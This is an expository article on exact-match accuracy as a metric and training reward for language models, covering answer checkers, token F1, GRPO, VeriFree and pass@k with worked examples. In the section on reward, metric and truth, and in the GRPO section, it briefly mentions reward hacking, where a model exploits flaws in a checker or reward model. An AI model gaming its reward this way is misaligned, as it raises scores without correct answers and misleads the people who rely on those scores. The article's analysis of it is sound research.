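# Exact-match accuracy as evaluation metric and training reward for fine-tuned language models

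## What exact-match accuracy is and how fine-tuned models are scored with it

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which a language model's final answer equals the dataset's stored correct answer. Each question counts as 1 or 0. Researchers use the measure when questions have short answers that a program can compare, such as a number, a name, a formula or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Scoring takes very little computation and no human reader. The measure began as a way to evaluate models, and researchers now also use the same check in training, where a program marks the model's answers and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The models are usually fine-tuned, meaning they were first trained on a large body of text and then trained further for a narrower purpose.

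### One word problem, from prompt to score

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, a dairy farmer named Mrs. Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon. How much did she earn? The dataset stores 616 as the reference answer.

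Evaluators rarely give the model only the question. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, puts eight worked examples before the question so that the model also writes out its steps. A response might read: this morning's milking gave 50 gallons, the three milkings together gave 200, she sold 176, "so her revenue was 616.00 dollars". When Cobbe's team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But when the model does write out steps, the answer is somewhere inside a longer text, and a program has to find it.

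An answer checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a model's output, normalises it, and compares it with the reference. Many papers call this program a verifier, but in the title of the GSM8K paper, "verifiers" are models trained to estimate whether a solution is right.

For GSM8K, the extractor in *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response, here 616.00. If the response had ended "she earned 616 dollars by selling 176 gallons", this crude rule would have returned 176, and a right answer would have scored 0. For competition mathematics, where answers can be formulas, *Tulu 3* uses three extraction methods because models often ignored the requested format. Using three methods instead of one sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points for the same model.

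Normalisation removes differences that should not affect the score. For answers in words, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual steps as converting everything to lower case, then deleting articles and punctuation. For mathematics, the rules standardise notation, for example by changing 616.00 to 616, and a checker may accept an answer with or without its unit. The checker can then test whether the two strings are identical, or use a computer-algebra program to test whether the two expressions have the same value.

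A question may have several acceptable answers. Write *a* for the extracted answer, *R* for the set of references and norm for the normalising step. The definition, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, state it for their own training reward, is then:

EM(*a*, *R*) = 1 if norm(*a*) = norm(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*, and 0 otherwise.

The answer to Mrs. Lim's problem scores 1. Exact-match accuracy is the mean score over all the questions. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026). A model that gets 1,155 of them right has an accuracy of 87.6%.

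The meaning of "exact match" (EM) varies slightly between papers. *PiCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, defines it as equality without normalisation. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) uses "exact match" only for the unnormalised comparison and calls the normalised one "quasi-exact match". Two papers that both report EM may therefore use different tests, and readers can only be sure by checking the code. Below, EM includes normalisation.

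### Token F1 and cover exact match

EM gives no credit for an answer that is nearly the reference, or that contains it along with other words. Two common alternatives do.

Token F1 compares the words of the answer with the words of the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. This simplifies to

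F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

When a question has several reference answers, evaluators take the highest F1 among them. *KORE* (2025) uses both token F1 and cover exact match, which is 1 if the answer contains the whole reference and 0 otherwise.

If a model answers "the city of Paris" and the reference is "Paris", normalisation turns the answer into "city of paris" and the reference into "paris". The two strings differ, so EM is 0. They share one word, and the answer has three words and the reference one, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Cover exact match is 1 because the answer contains the reference. The table shows three more answers to the same question, all scored after normalisation.

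| Answer (reference: "Paris") | EM | Token F1 | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "the city of Paris" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not Paris" | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "the French capital" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a flaw in both lenient scores, where a denial gets a higher F1 than a correct four-word answer. The last row shows a flaw in all three scores. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that, as a reward for open-ended questions, EM is too strict with correct answers that use other words, while F1 can be misleadingly high for false answers that share many words with the reference.

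How much this matters depends on what models write. *HiPRAG* (2025), a paper on agents that answer questions using a search tool, adopts cover exact match as its main metric because current models tend to wrap a short answer in an explanation. It reports that a manual check of 100 randomly sampled answers agreed with the metric on 98% of them. This is good evidence for the metric on that system's answers, but the sample is small, and a model trained to score well on cover exact match might write differently.

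### Where the conventions come from

Reporting normalised EM alongside token F1 goes back to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from Stanford. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, with each answer a stretch of text from the passage. They chose this format partly because it is easier to evaluate than free text. Two readers may still mark slightly different stretches, so the team collected at least two further answers for every question in the development and test sets. These made the evaluation more robust and provided a measure of human performance, which was 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1. The F1 score is almost ten points higher because F1 gives partial credit to answers that share words with a reference but don't match it exactly.

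The boxed answer comes from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues put every final answer inside the LaTeX command that draws a box, so that a checker can find it within a long solution. They also set rules for writing the reference answers, such as giving probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. The checker ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. They wanted each answer to have only one form after normalisation, so that exact match would be sufficient and the looser word-overlap scores used for translation would not be needed. They judged that these rules cover nearly all the equivalent forms that occur in practice.

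GSM8K, released later in 2021, used a simpler format in which each solution ends with a single number after a fixed marker. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, used SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to compare final answers. It also stated the rule that most later work has followed: a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

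### Two ways of fine-tuning a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce written example responses to questions. At every position in an example, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the example, and training lowers it over all the tokens. Cobbe's team fine-tuned their baseline models this way on the worked solutions of GSM8K. SFT uses no answer checker, and the loss treats the tokens of "68 - 18 = 50" the same way as those of the final answer, 616.

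Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires questions and a way to check answers, but no example responses. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a process in which the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, a program scores each one 1 or 0, and an update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them from GSM8K and MATH. For those two datasets, the reward was 10 if the extracted answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. A penalty reduces the reward as the model drifts from its starting point.

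Many RLVR systems make the update with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, so that a response counts as good only if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and uses the other responses to the same question as the yardstick. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a concrete setting: 16 responses to each question, and 32 questions in each training step. Every response *i* receives a reward *r*, and from it an "advantage":

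*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If the checker accepts 4 of the 16 responses to Mrs. Lim's problem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token in a response, including the working, gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, with limits on how much one step can change the model. An accepted response has a larger effect on the update when few responses are accepted. If the checker accepts only 1 of the 16, that response's advantage is about +3.87.

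If the checker accepts all 16 responses or none of them, every reward equals the mean, so comparing them provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

GRPO can be used with or without an answer checker. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model, a neural network trained to rate solutions. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules instead, because DeepSeek had observed that models tend to exploit a reward model's mistakes during long training runs.

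### How precise an accuracy is

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for scores of 0 and 1. With accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions it is

√( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* ).

The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 84.3% on GSM8K before RLVR and 87.6% after. With *n* = 1,319, the standard error of the second score is √(0.876 × 0.124 / 1,319) = 0.0091, or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from 85.8% to 89.4%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.35 points, so the gain of 3.3 points is about 2.4 standard errors. The gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Miller recommends comparing two models question by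 question, which usually narrows the interval because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but reading-comprehension datasets ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, one such dataset, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Token F1 takes fractional values, so it needs the ordinary sample variance in place of *a*(1 − *a*). The formula also does not cover differences between training runs. Some of the 8-billion-parameter runs in *Tulu 3* reached 89.4% on GSM8K, though those models tended to do worse on other tests.

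### Reward, metric and truth

The reward is the number that training is meant to raise, and the metric is the number researchers report when they evaluate the trained model. Neither is guaranteed to reflect whether the model's answers are correct.

*Tulu 3* uses the same extraction rules for GSM8K in training and evaluation, so its reward is close to its metric. Elsewhere the two differ by design. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, gives equal weight to accuracy and format. A response with the right boxed answer therefore earns less if it lacks the tags that should enclose its reasoning, but the reported accuracy does not depend on the tags. For the model's successor, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language to improve readability, even though tests showed that it slightly lowered performance. Wan and colleagues trained their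 first agent on token F1 but tested it with another language model as the judge, because a human judge was too expensive.

Both numbers can also differ from true correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish false negatives, which are right answers that the checker rejects, from false positives, which are wrong answers that it accepts. For example, a response that gives Mrs. Lim's revenue as "six hundred and sixteen dollars" is right, but an extractor that looks for digits will miss it. The dataset can also contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have errors that break them, and 2% of the test set would be about 26 problems. If the reference answer to such a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly scores 0 and a model that repeats the error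 scores 1. During training, a model can also learn to exploit a flaw in the checker, which raises its reward without making its answers more correct. Researchers call this reward hacking or gaming. Estimating true correctness requires judging a sample of answers without relying on the checker, as the *HiPRAG* team did with their sample of a hundred.

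## What training on exact match optimises, compared with imitating reference answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of reference solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), when the reward is exact match, raises the probability that the model's own response passes the answer checker, whatever its wording. The two objectives often agree, but they can rank two models in opposite orders.

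### The expected reward is the success probability

Take a single question. The model gives every possible response *o* a probability π(*o*), and these probabilities add up to 1. Let *r*(*o*) be 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 if it does not. The expected reward of one sampled response is

*J* = Σ π(*o*) *r*(*o*) = *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Rejected responses contribute nothing, so *J* is the summed probability of all the accepted ones, which is the success probability *p*. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, *p* determines the whole distribution of a reward that is always 0 or 1.

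For Mrs. Lim's milk problem, the accepted responses include the dataset's own solution, the same steps reworded or reordered, and any response that contains a mistake but still ends in 616. Each has a tiny probability, and *p* is the sum of these probabilities. The average of *p* over a set of questions is the expected exact-match accuracy on that set if the evaluator samples one response per question with the same settings as in training.

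Training raises *p* by moving the model's parameters along the gradient ∇*p*, the direction in which *p* grows fastest. Exact match looks unsuitable for this, because EM stays at 0 until the answer is right and then jumps to 1, which leaves no slope to follow. But the score of a given response does not depend on the parameters. Only the response's probability does, and that changes smoothly. So

∇*p* = Σ *r*(*o*) ∇π(*o*) = Σ π(*o*) *r*(*o*) ∇log π(*o*).

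The second step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π to turn the sum into an average over responses drawn from the model. A program can estimate this average without listing every response by sampling a few, running the checker on them, and averaging *r*(*o*) ∇log π(*o*). Williams published this procedure in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The checker can be any program, because the procedure uses only its scores and never differentiates the metric.

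### Imitating one written solution

SFT on a written solution *s* minimises the cross-entropy −log π(*s*), so each step moves the parameters along ∇log π(*s*). REINFORCE uses the same kind of term, but it samples the text from the model instead of taking it from the dataset, and it weights the term by the score instead of always using a weight of 1.

Under SFT, a correct solution that nobody wrote down earns no credit. Suppose that two models have these probabilities on the milk problem:

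| | Probability of the written solution | Cross-entropy on it | Success probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 |

By cross-entropy, A is the better model, because it is more likely to reproduce the dataset's solution word for word. By exact match, B is better: it solves the problem in 60% of attempts, mostly in wordings of its own, while A succeeds in 25%. (Real probabilities are far lower. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003.)

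The loss does set a lower bound on *p*, because the written solution *s* is itself an accepted response, so *p* is at least π(*s*). If SFT could drive the loss to 0, *p* would be 1. In practice training stops far short of that, so reversals like this one remain possible.

*Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization* (Koyamada, Kikuchi et al., 2017) distinguishes two discrepancies between training and evaluation. First, the training loss does not include the metric that evaluators report. Second, during SFT the model always continues from a correct beginning, but when it answers a question it continues from whatever it has written so far. For example, a dataset of correct solutions never shows the model how to continue after it has mistakenly computed 68 − 18 as 40. An exact-match reward on the model's own samples removes both discrepancies.

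### When only one string is correct

The two objectives differ even if there is no reasoning to write and only one acceptable answer. The written solution and the accepted response are then the same string, and the cross-entropy is −log *p*. On a single question a lower loss now always means a higher *p*. On two questions it need not:

| | *p* on question 1 | *p* on question 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean log-loss |
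|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Suppose one model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a second model gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The second model has higher expected accuracy, because accuracy depends on the sum of the probabilities, which is 1.1 rather than 1.0. It also has higher log-loss, because log-loss rises as their product falls, and the product is 0.18 rather than 0.25.

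*RL2ML* (2026) explains the same difference using gradients. Since ∇log *p* = (1/*p*) ∇*p*, cross-entropy weights each question by 1/*p*, while expected EM weights them all by 1. A question with *p* = 0.2 therefore counts five times as much under cross-entropy as under expected EM, and one with *p* = 0.9 only 1.1 times as much. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the usual reward as a first-order approximation of the likelihood objective.

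An exact-match reward also does not train the model to give calibrated probabilities. Suppose the answer to a certain type of question is X in 70% of cases and Y in the rest, and the model cannot tell which cases are which. If it answers X with probability *x*, its expected EM is 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), which is highest when it always answers X (*x* = 1). Cross-entropy is lowest at *x* = 0.7, the actual frequency of X. *SanSi* (2026) makes the same point about this kind of reward for a model that picks one of several options.

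That paper's remedy is to subtract from the score the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. The average update then follows the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target ones, which is again lowest at 0.7. In three training runs, accuracy stayed within a point of the supervised result, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller each time. The remedy requires a probability for each option, which is easy to compute for a short list but hard for free-form responses with long reasoning.

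### A group of eight responses under GRPO

GRPO replaces the raw score with the advantage. If the model writes eight responses to a question and the checker accepts two, the advantage is +1.73 for each accepted response and −0.58 for each rejected one. These values are the same as with 4 accepted out of 16, because they depend only on the share of responses accepted.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a simplified form of the update, which is the average of advantage times ∇log π over the eight responses. The advantages sum to +3.46 for the two accepted responses and −3.46 for the six rejected ones, so the update moves probability from the rejected responses to the accepted ones.

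Subtracting the mean leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own responses. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. For large groups the standard deviation is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so GRPO multiplies each question's gradient by about the inverse of that. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) works out what several algorithms maximise when the reward is 0 or 1. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average of *p*. Training only on the correct samples maximises something close to the average of log *p*, and GRPO something close to the average of arcsin √*p*. The weights that follow from these functions, up to a constant factor, are:

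| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | Log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

GRPO thus gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. In the two-question example, its function still scores the second model higher, at 0.86 against 0.79. All three functions are highest when *p* is 1 on every question, but no model achieves this, so the choice of function matters.

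If the checker rejects all eight responses in a group, the group gives no training signal. This is the main drawback of a binary reward, and it is worst on the questions that the model most needs to learn. If the checker accepts each response with probability *p*, it rejects all eight with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 10% at *p* = 0.25, 66% at *p* = 0.05 and 92% at *p* = 0.01. SFT avoids this problem because a written solution gives a usable gradient however low a probability the model assigns to it.

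*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) analyses the version without a baseline, where a single sample yields a zero gradient with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is small, most samples therefore don't update the model, and the rare success causes a disproportionately large update. A binary reward also gives every rejected response the same score, so a solution to the milk problem that is wrong only in the last multiplication scores 0, just as an incoherent response does.

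### From translation metrics to MIXER

Machine translation researchers had the same argument more than twenty years ago. They trained systems on likelihood but evaluated them with automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed training on the error measure instead. Translation systems then ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) explains that the method calculates exactly how the errors on a given set of candidates change as each weight changes, then picks the best values. This needs no gradient, but searching along one weight at a time is impractical for a neural network with millions of weights.

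Minimum risk training suits neural networks better. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) defines the risk of a source sentence as

risk = Σ *P*(*y*) Δ(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the model's probability for translation *y*, and Δ(*y*) measures how far *y* falls short of the reference, for example by its sentence-level BLEU score with a minus sign. If we set Δ to 1 − EM, the risk is 1 − *p*, so an exact-match reward is minimum risk training with a different loss. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) notes that the loss need not be differentiable, and that in practice the sum covers a limited set of candidates because nobody can search all possible translations. The system in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which adopted the method to remove the "disconnect" between likelihood training and BLEU evaluation, used 20 samples.

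In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook (2015) used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to write headlines, translations and image captions. As rewards they chose BLEU and ROUGE-2, a recall score over pairs of adjacent words, "since these are the metrics we use at test time". The first obstacle was that an untrained network will practically never write a headline that earns a useful reward, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines. A group of eight wrong answers illustrates the same problem.

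Their algorithm, MIXER, therefore starts from imitation and gradually moves away from it. The network first trains on cross-entropy alone for several passes through the data. It then trains with REINFORCE on the last two or three words of each sequence and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. After more passes, REINFORCE is extended backwards by another two or three words, and this repeats until it covers the whole sequence. A small regression model predicts the reward from the network's internal state, and training subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, much as GRPO subtracts the group mean.

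The team compared MIXER with cross-entropy training and with Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which sometimes feeds the network its own previous word during training but keeps cross-entropy as the loss. In all cases the network chose the most likely word at each step.

| Task (metric) | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
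| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER is best on every task. In translation, DAD achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without using BLEU in training, so most of that gain may come from training on text the network generated itself. For headlines, DAD lowered the score, so the reward itself looks more important there.

A further experiment on the headline task compared training on ROUGE-2 with training on BLEU. The network trained on ROUGE-2 scored 16.22 on that metric, against 15.1 for the network trained on BLEU. On BLEU, the network trained on BLEU scored 9.32, while the one trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80, considerably worse than the 8.16 achieved by imitating reference headlines with cross-entropy training. Ranzato and colleagues read these results as showing how important it is to train on the test metric. The results are equally good evidence that a gain on the trained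 metric can come with a loss on a related one. The paper reports only automatic scores and a few sample outputs, so it does not establish which headlines readers would prefer.

Plain REINFORCE, starting from an untrained network, never converged in a reasonable time. Mixing the two losses without the gradual schedule also failed. Koyamada and colleagues attribute such failures to a trade-off. Sampling from the model removes the mismatch between training and test text, but a weak model produces few high-reward samples. They proposed a family of objectives between likelihood and expected reward, and on the same German–English data the best scored 28.02 BLEU, against 27.96 for likelihood alone. Their likelihood baseline also slightly exceeded the 27.7 they quote for an earlier system by Bahdanau and colleagues, which combined likelihood with reinforcement learning. The apparent benefit of training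 on the metric therefore depends a good deal on how well the imitation baseline is tuned.

A large pretrained model starts from a much better position than Ranzato's networks did. It already solves many arithmetic problems some of the time, so groups with both accepted and rejected responses are common from the first training step.

### Replacing the sampled answer with its probability

Sampling an answer and checking it is a noisy way to measure the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, which the model can compute. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called VeriFree that uses this probability as the reward. The model writes its reasoning *z* as usual. The program then replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer *y* and reads off π(*y* | *z*), the probability that the model gives to *y* after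 that reasoning. The method needs no answer checker.

To see how this relates to exact match, split the success probability into the choice of reasoning and the choice of answer *a*:

*p* = Σ π(*z*) Σ π(*a* | *z*) EM(*a*).

The first sum runs over all possible reasoning and the second over all possible answers. If the checker accepts only the single string *y*, every term of the inner sum is 0 except the one for *y*, and

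*p* = Σ π(*z*) π(*y* | *z*).

The right-hand side is the expected VeriFree reward, so the two methods have the same objective and, on average, the same gradient. Suppose the model writes one of two arguments about the milk problem with equal probability, then answers 616 with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Exact match gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. VeriFree gives 0.9 or 0.1, also with a mean of 0.5 but a variance of 0.16. Zhou's team prove that the variance of the gradient estimate is never higher for VeriFree than for exact match.

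Less noise helps when a group contains no accepted response. If π(*y* | *z*) lies between 0.01 and 0.05 for each of eight arguments, the checker will most likely return eight zeros, but VeriFree still separates the better arguments from the worse. The average update is just as small, but each group now provides some information about it.

The gradient of the VeriFree objective is the average over *z* of

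π(*y* | *z*) × ( ∇log π(*z*) + ∇log π(*y* | *z*) ).

The first term reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second trains the model to imitate the reference answer, weighted by the probability the model currently gives that answer. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, give this imitation term a fixed weight of 1. Zhou's team illustrate the danger of a fixed weight with an example in which the reasoning arrives at 7 apples but the reference answer is 6. A fixed weight trains the model to write 6 after that reasoning, whereas VeriFree gives the example very little weight because the model assigns 6 a low probability there.

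The equality with exact match holds only when the checker accepts a single string. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and, after some reasoning, the model writes "8/5" with probability 0.5 and "1.6" with probability 0.4. A checker that treats the two as equal gives an expected reward of 0.9. VeriFree gives 0.5 and pushes the model towards the reference's way of writing the answer. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data for mathematics, results improved only slightly, so relying on a single reference string did little harm on that data.

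The VeriFree experiments used Qwen3 models trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields and tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The comparison models were trained with rewards from a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged their answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. At 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy was almost the same, at 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the judge. The judge's reward also penalised answers with the wrong format or length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the reference answer's probability instead of scoring a sampled answer.

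The probability of a long answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a single unlikely token can make it tiny. Zhou's team kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product with the mean of the token probabilities. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.006 and the mean is 0.54. If the first token's probability rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, but the mean rises only to 0.55. RLPR subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that reasoning earns no reward on easy answers unless it raises the score. It also drops questions on which the rewards hardly vary.

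Using the mean makes training steadier, but the reward is no longer the probability of an exact match. In the example, the model would produce the reference answer in 0.6% of attempts and still earn a reward of 0.54 before the subtraction. RLPR's reward is therefore closer to a partial-credit score. On TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, Yu's team measured 55.4% for RLPR and 47.6% for their own reproduction of VeriFree. When they replaced the mean in RLPR with the sequence likelihood, which is a product, the score fell to 33.5%, so the choice between the two matters a great deal on data with longer answers.

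A more recent method gives graded rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (CER), Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) score an answer *a* by the probability that the model would give the reference answer after the kind of reasoning that leads it to *a*. On a counting problem with the reference answer 14, the answer 14 received 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received almost nothing. They prove that when only one string counts as correct, the expected value of CER is *p*, the same as for exact match.

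However, equal expected values can still lead to different updates. The reward in CER depends on the model's parameters, but Xiao's team treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient. As a result, CER can train a model only if its reasoning varies. If the model answers without any reasoning, CER is the same for every answer it could give, so the average update is zero even though *p* could still be raised.

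Xiao and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3 models with each of these rewards. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, four in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions from many fields. "String match" means the answer must be identical to the reference, and "rule-based" means a checker that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

| Reward | General data, 4B model | General data, 8B model | Maths data, 4B model | Maths data, 8B model |
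|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

String match and VeriFree have the same objective in expectation, yet VeriFree scores 4 to 5 points higher on the mathematics data and 1 to 2 points lower on the general data. These gaps must come from noise in the gradient estimates, implementation details, or chance variation between runs. Answer length may explain part of the lower score on general data, since Xiao's team do not mention a length limit like the one Zhou's team used. VeriFree was also slower in this comparison, taking 58.7 hours against 45.2 for string match, because computing the probability of the reference answer requires an extra pass through the model.

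## Matching the reward to how answers are sampled at test time

Training with an exact-match reward raises *p*, the probability that the checker accepts one sampled response. But "exact-match accuracy" can refer to at least four metrics, some of which depend on more than *p*. Averaging the scores of several sampled responses to each question estimates *p*. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same response. Under majority vote, the evaluator samples many responses and scores only the most frequent answer. Pass@k counts a question as solved if the checker accepts at least one of *k* sampled responses.

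Suppose two models answer the milk problem without writing out any steps, and each answer is a single token. The first model gives 616 a probability of 0.30 and 679, the result of ignoring the 18 gallons, a probability of 0.45. The second gives 616 a probability of 0.25 and every other answer at most 0.10.

| | Average over samples | Greedy decoding | Majority vote (many samples) | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
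| First model | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Second model | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

The exact-match reward favours the first model, as does pass@10. Greedy decoding and majority vote favour the second.

### How pass@k depends on p

If the *k* responses are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, pass@*k* is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A question the model almost always gets wrong therefore counts as solved nearly two times in three. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 on another question adds 0.4 to the expected reward but almost nothing to pass@100, which was already almost 1.

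Evaluators usually estimate pass@k by drawing *n* responses, where *n* is at least *k*, and calculating the share of all groups of *k* that contain at least one accepted response. If the checker accepts one response out of four, that response belongs to three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct response. Unit tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for formal mathematics. An exact-match checker needs the reference answer, which nobody has for a new question, so for such questions pass@k mainly measures which problems a model can solve at all.

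### When more imitation lowers pass@k

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 MATH problems with the usual cross-entropy loss. The model learned to give the answer without reasoning. They tested it on 500 other problems after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
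|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Pass@1 rose with every epoch, while pass@256 and pass@4K fell with every epoch. This can happen only when there is more than one question, because on a single question pass@k always rises with *p*. For example, a model that always solves one of two questions and never the other has a pass@k of 50% for every *k*. A model that solves each question in 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@k exceeds 50% from *k* = 7 onward.

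Chen's team blame overconfidence. The model gave its greedy answer more and more probability throughout training, yet only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, more samples mostly repeat that answer. Easy training problems made the overconfidence worse, and late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones lowered pass@256 on the test set.

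Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces the loss −log *p* with

−log( 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ),

where *p* is the probability of the reference answer and *N* is the planned number of samples. This is minus the log of the probability that the answer appears at least once in *N* attempts. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as *p* grows. For *N* = 256, the factor is 0.99 at *p* = 0.0001, 0.58 at *p* = 1/256 and 0.03 at *p* = 0.02. Training therefore almost stops pushing on a problem once the model is likely to solve it within 256 attempts.

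The best model for each number of test samples was one trained with an *N* close to that number. Models trained for large *N* did poorly at pass@1.
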